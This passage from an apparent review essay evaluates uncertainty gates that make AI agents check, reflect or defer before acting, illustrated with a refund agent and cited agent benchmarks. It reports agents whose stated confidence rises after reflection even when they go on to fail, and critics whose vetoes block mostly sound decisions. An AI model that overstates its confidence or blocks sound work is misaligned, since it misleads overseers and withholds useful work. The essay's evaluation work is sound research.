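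Agolli's reply uses an invented set of 1,000 conclusions, all of which an outside evaluator has warned about. The reasoning is sound in 100 and unsound in 900. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, and keeping an unsound one loses a point. Dropping them all scores 0, and keeping them all scores −800. But suppose the part of the agent that decides what to keep can detect an internal signal, present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with that signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

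The self-critic, a separate part of the agent, can't use this signal but has its own clue. It judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. The table shows its verdicts on the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Critic approves | 38 | 1 |
| Critic rejects | 57 | 44 |

If the critic had a veto, the agent would lose 57 sound conclusions along with 44 unsound ones, and its score would fall from 50 to 37. The critic is right 92% of the time overall but only 44% of the time when its veto would change anything. As with the shop's 95% score, a good average hides poor accuracy in the cases that matter for the decision.

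The critic's objections are still useful. Only one in 39 of the conclusions it approves is unsound, compared with 44 in 101 of those it rejects. Suppose the agent has to report its conclusions and can check whether each one is sound, losing 0.2 points per check. Checking the 101 disputed conclusions and reporting only the sound ones scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, compared with 57 − 44 = 13 for reporting them all unchecked and 0 for withholding them. Agolli concludes that an objection justifies a closer look, but that the critic should be allowed to remove conclusions only if there is evidence that its removals improve the results.

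The right answer depends on the stakes. If the 101 disputed conclusions were refund decisions, with each correct one gaining 1 and each mistake losing 9, acting on them all would be worth 57 − 9 × 44 = −339. Letting the critic block unchecked action would be much better than ignoring it, although most of the decisions it blocked would be right. Checking every decision first, at 0.4 per check, would be better still, with a total of 16.6. Agolli accepts that an objection can have more authority over a risky action than over a belief.

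We don't know whether current agents resemble the one in the example. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown a model using a signal of sound reasoning that is unavailable to its self-assessment. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which a probe of a model's internal states separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own assessment did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.74), but the experiment tested whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. It also cites a more directly relevant 2024 study, in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is a reason not to let a model's revised answer automatically replace its original one.

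A missing or outdated record still matters even when a critic has given its verdict, because that verdict is one more judgement by a fallible model. Software, by contrast, can confirm without asking the model that the carrier's system returned nothing, or that the agent last read the policy at nine o'clock. The shop then needs to know only how often the agent is right in such cases and what a mistake would cost.

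## How well do agents perform when doubt makes them check, ask or hand over?

A gate sits between choosing an action and carrying it out. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as approving the refund, but doesn't carry it out yet.
2. Software computes one or more signals. These might be the probability of the token "approve", the agent's stated confidence, whether the carrier's system returned a record, or how long ago the agent read the policy.
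3. The software compares the signals with a threshold or rule.
4. If the action passes, the software executes it. Otherwise the agent searches, asks the customer, thinks again, or defers to a stronger model or a member of staff.
5. If the agent has learned something new, it proposes an action again and the gate repeats the test.

### Judging a gate

Coverage is the share of decisions that the agent makes alone, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. In an invented example, the refund agent proposes 100 decisions, 12 of them wrong, and the shop tries different confidence thresholds.

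| Confidence needed to act | Coverage | Wrong actions | Risk | Right decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 | 12.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 8 | 8.9% | 6 |
| 90% | 70% | 4 | 5.7% | 22 |
| 95% | 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 49 |

A gate that stopped decisions at random would leave the risk at about 12% at any coverage, so random stopping is a natural baseline. A comparison of two gates is fair only at the same coverage, because a gate with an informative signal can reduce its risk just by acting less often.

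The table doesn't show what happens to the decisions the agent hands over. Lin and colleagues explain that deferring is worthwhile only if the other decision-maker is expected to do better by enough to justify asking. If the carrier has deleted its logs, a member of staff may be no more likely than the agent to reach the right decision, so handing over the most doubtful case might achieve nothing. In longer tasks, a developer also needs to measure how many tasks the agent completes, what they cost, and how many the intervention causes to fail.

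### Deferring to a larger model

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that passes uncertain steps from a small model to a large one. They measure uncertainty by perplexity, which they calculate as the average negative log probability of the action's tokens. It rises as the length-normalised probability described earlier falls. If perplexity exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the agent's action. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice tasks, aiming for about five large-model calls per task, so it reflects a call budget rather than the harm a mistake could do.

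The experiments used two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks through text commands, and in MiniGrid it finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. The table shows results for 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
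| Deferring at random | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Deferring by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

The gate matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% of the calls and 36% of the cost. But random deferral provided 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement over the small model, so most of the benefit came from consulting GPT-5.2 at all. The remaining 3.8 points could be due to chance in this comparison. However, deferring based on perplexity beat random deferral in every combination of models and environments, which suggests a real but modest advantage. On MiniGrid, the gate raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random deferral and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

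Most of the ALFWorld calls came late in a task, when the small model was already doing badly. They were more expensive because the large model had a longer log to read, and a late call is less useful if an earlier step caused the problem. The large model also works from the same log as the small one, so it can correct poor reasoning about a delivery record but can't supply a record that nobody has fetched.

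### Reflecting when stated confidence is low

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), an agent's stated confidence determines whether it acts or reconsiders. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts, all of which stay in its log. If confidence is below a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%, the system discards the proposal and asks for three new ones that address the doubts. It favours an action that appears in several of the new proposals with high confidence. If the combined score for agreement and confidence is still too low, the agent rereads its full history and tries again.

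The table shows the share of tasks completed on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence signal | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Agreement between samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Stated doubts kept in the log, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

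Most of the gain came from reflection. But comparing the full system with reflection that ignores confidence doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence gate, because the full system also generates three alternatives and can reread its history.

Zhang and colleagues write that their system corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes. Those rates would raise the success rate on ALFWorld by only about three percentage points, but the table shows a gain of 10.7 points. That is exactly 14.3 − 3.6, so the percentages seem to be shares of all tasks. If so, the system corrected about 39% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost about 6% of its successes.

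A threshold of about 90% gave the best balance between success and cost. At 95%, the agent began to check trivial steps, which raised cost sharply but success only slightly. Reflection also raised the agent's confidence, often by more in tasks that went on to fail than in those that succeeded. A developer who lets an action through because the agent's confidence rose after reflection may therefore be approving a mistake.

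### Why predicting failure isn't enough

Suppose an intervention rescues 40% of failing tasks and spoils 6% of successful ones. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, intervening in every task gains 16 percentage points and loses 3.6. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the same policy gains 4 points and loses 5.4. A perfect failure predictor would avoid the losses, but the gain would still be only 4 points, because the intervention doesn't rescue the other 60% of failing tasks.

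*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interventions by a critic consistently harmed agents with high success rates and modestly helped those with low success rates. Even with an idealised critic and favourable conditions, the estimated benefit was about one to three points. The paper recommends a small pilot to measure how often interventions rescue failing tasks and how often they disrupt successful ones.

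Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured these effects step by step. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They then returned to every step except the last, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. The message came from one of four sources:

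- the agent's own reflection
- a critic that could check the work in a copy of the environment
- a stronger model that chose the next action
- an adviser with notes on common failures

The effect of intervening at a step is the new score minus the original score. About 82,000 of these continuations show what a gate achieved by intervening and what it would have achieved by intervening at the steps where it did nothing.

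On AppWorld, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Some of this drop may come from running the agent again, because a perfect score can only stay the same or fall.

The measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the step where help was useful. P(True), the self-check described earlier, was among the worst at detecting Gemma's failures, but its ranking of steps tracked the benefit of intervening most consistently. Even so, the typical correlation within a run was only 0.15 for advice based on common failures. In runs the agent could still rescue, a judge usually located the first error in the last third, while intervening helped most in the middle. In the refund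 case, the error might be approving a claim under the old policy, but the best time to intervene could be several steps earlier, before the agent bases its whole argument on that policy.

Li and colleagues trained a gate that uses all 14 measures and the step number to predict the effect of intervening. They set its threshold to limit the share of successful runs it would disturb, using training runs to choose a limit between 5% and 30%. They also tested the triggers from the two systems described above on the same runs. The next table shows results when the gates operated during a task. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except on WebShop, where they are average scores out of 100.

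| | No gate | Self-assessed confidence | Perplexity | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The perplexity trigger added 16.9 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, but intervening once in every run added 16.5, so choosing which runs to intervene in made little difference. On AppWorld, intervening in every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points. A good result on one environment therefore doesn't show that a trigger picks the right runs.

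These tests cover only the triggers, not other parts of the original systems such as Zhang and colleagues' three alternative proposals. Li and colleagues also designed the winning gate, which needs thousands of repeated runs for each environment, agent and type of intervention. A shop couldn't collect such data by repeatedly issuing real refunds, so it would need a realistic simulation.

Training a gate on measured effects helped most when the gate reviewed a finished run and could roll it back. With Gemma on AppWorld, this gate reached 73.4%, compared with 69.3% for a gate trained to predict failure and 69.0% for no gate. The difference was smaller during a task, where the gate trained on measured effects reached 73.6% and the one trained to predict failure reached 72.5%.

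### Confidence compared with a step counter

Lin and colleagues compared simple signals under one protocol. At every step, an agent stated the chance that its whole task would succeed and its confidence in the current action. They also calculated the running product of the action confidences. As a baseline, they fitted a predictor that used only the number of steps so far. The table shows how well each signal separated successful runs from failing ones, measured by AUROC across all steps. HotpotQA is the set of two-paragraph questions described earlier.

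| | Stated chance of success | Product of action scores | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the number of steps taken predicted failure much better than the agent's stated chance of success, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. The product of action scores shrinks with every step, so it may have predicted failure there partly because it reflects the step count. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, the product of action scores did significantly better than the step count for Qwen. The stated chance of success had a smaller advantage, which could be luck. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the step count was about as good as guessing (AUROC 0.495), and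 both confidence signals did significantly better.

The errors in stated confidence also changed during a task. Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success on ALFWorld was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A gate that stops the agent when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would tend to stop it too often early on and too rarely later. In runs with a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through, when the model's average confidence in its action was 86%. Only 10% of those runs succeeded.

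Zhang and colleagues report a much higher AUROC, 0.913, for the ordinary agent's confidence on ALFWorld. They used different models and also calculated this score from confidence at the last step, when an agent often has evidence of whether it has finished the task. Confidence at that point is useful for deciding whether to accept a result, but it comes too late for a gate meant to prevent the failure.

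Lin and colleagues present these experiments to illustrate how to evaluate signals, so the table isn't a ranking of methods. It leaves out semantic entropy and trained predictors, and none of the tasks tested what happens when records conflict or go out of date.

### Gates that check the evidence

Some gates check the records directly. In Song's design, the agent may not act while a required item is unresolved. It must abstain or escalate, and name the missing item. It asks for clarification only when the request is unclear, so the shop can see whether the evidence or the request caused the delay.

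*TRACE* (2026) applies two checks in turn and illustrates them with a family trip in which a new hotel booking replaces a cancelled one. The system first rules out an old pickup arrangement that conflicts with the new booking because it names the old hotel. It then checks whether the remaining records cover everything the task needs. They don't, because nobody has confirmed a pickup from the new hotel, so the agent waits.

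*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested a gate that checks where a record came from and whether it is still current. The agents in this study manage computer networks. The researchers replayed evidence from three tasks, three times each, under five conditions.

| Evidence | Accepted by content alone | Accepted by source and freshness checks |
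|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Substituted record | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Out of date after a fault | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Current, showing the fault | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Adding a language model as a second verifier changed none of the decisions. The perfect scores show that fixed checks can catch faults invisible in a record's content, but the researchers planted exactly the kinds of fault the checks look for. The 45 cases also come from only three original runs.

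*Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) describes a gate that sends a finding for review if information is missing, if a fact has no source, or if the model gives inconsistent answers across five calls. A violation sent for review stays recorded as a violation in the meantime, so uncertainty can't turn it into a pass. The experiments didn't evaluate the source check, because the model's test outputs contained no source references for individual findings.

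Evidence checks and confidence scores should catch different mistakes. A freshness check can stop a refund based on an old policy even when the agent is 99% sure. It can't detect that the agent misread a complete and current delivery log, but low token probabilities might reveal that mistake.

### The missing comparison

We found no experiment that compares a gate based on missing, conflicting or old evidence with one based on a confidence score on the same tasks. The network study comes closest, but its baseline used an assessment of the evidence's content, not a confidence score.

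A direct comparison could start with refund files that have known right answers. Each file would appear in several versions: complete, without its delivery record, with contradictory logs, and with a policy that changes after the agent reads it. Other versions should contain harmless oddities, such as a missing record that doesn't affect the decision, a contradiction from a worthless source, or an old policy that is still in force. Without these, a gate that stopped everything unusual would look perfect. Some files should contain a fault that nobody listed, like the product recall, and others should have good evidence that is easy to misread.

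The researchers would save the agent's log just before each decision and test the same proposed action under five conditions: no gate, random stopping, a confidence threshold, evidence rules, and rules combined with confidence. The four gates should each stop the same number of decisions. The agent's instructions should also stay the same, because just asking agents to report conflicts lowered GPT-5's accuracy in the earlier experiment.

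In the first stage, every stopped decision would go to the same reviewer, so any difference in results would come from which decisions were stopped. In the second stage, the gates could trigger different responses. The evidence rules might fetch the missing record or show the agent the current policy, which helped in the clinic test, while the confidence gate might trigger reflection or a stronger model. The researchers would then continue each run with and without the intervention, as Li and colleagues did, and count the mistakes prevented, the correct decisions turned into mistakes, the tasks completed and the cost.

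To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 6% to 3%, the experiment would need about 750 completed actions per gate if the gates handled separate files, and probably fewer if they handled the same ones. Results should be reported separately for each kind of fault, because a gate that handles missing records well could have the lowest average risk only because the test contained many of them.
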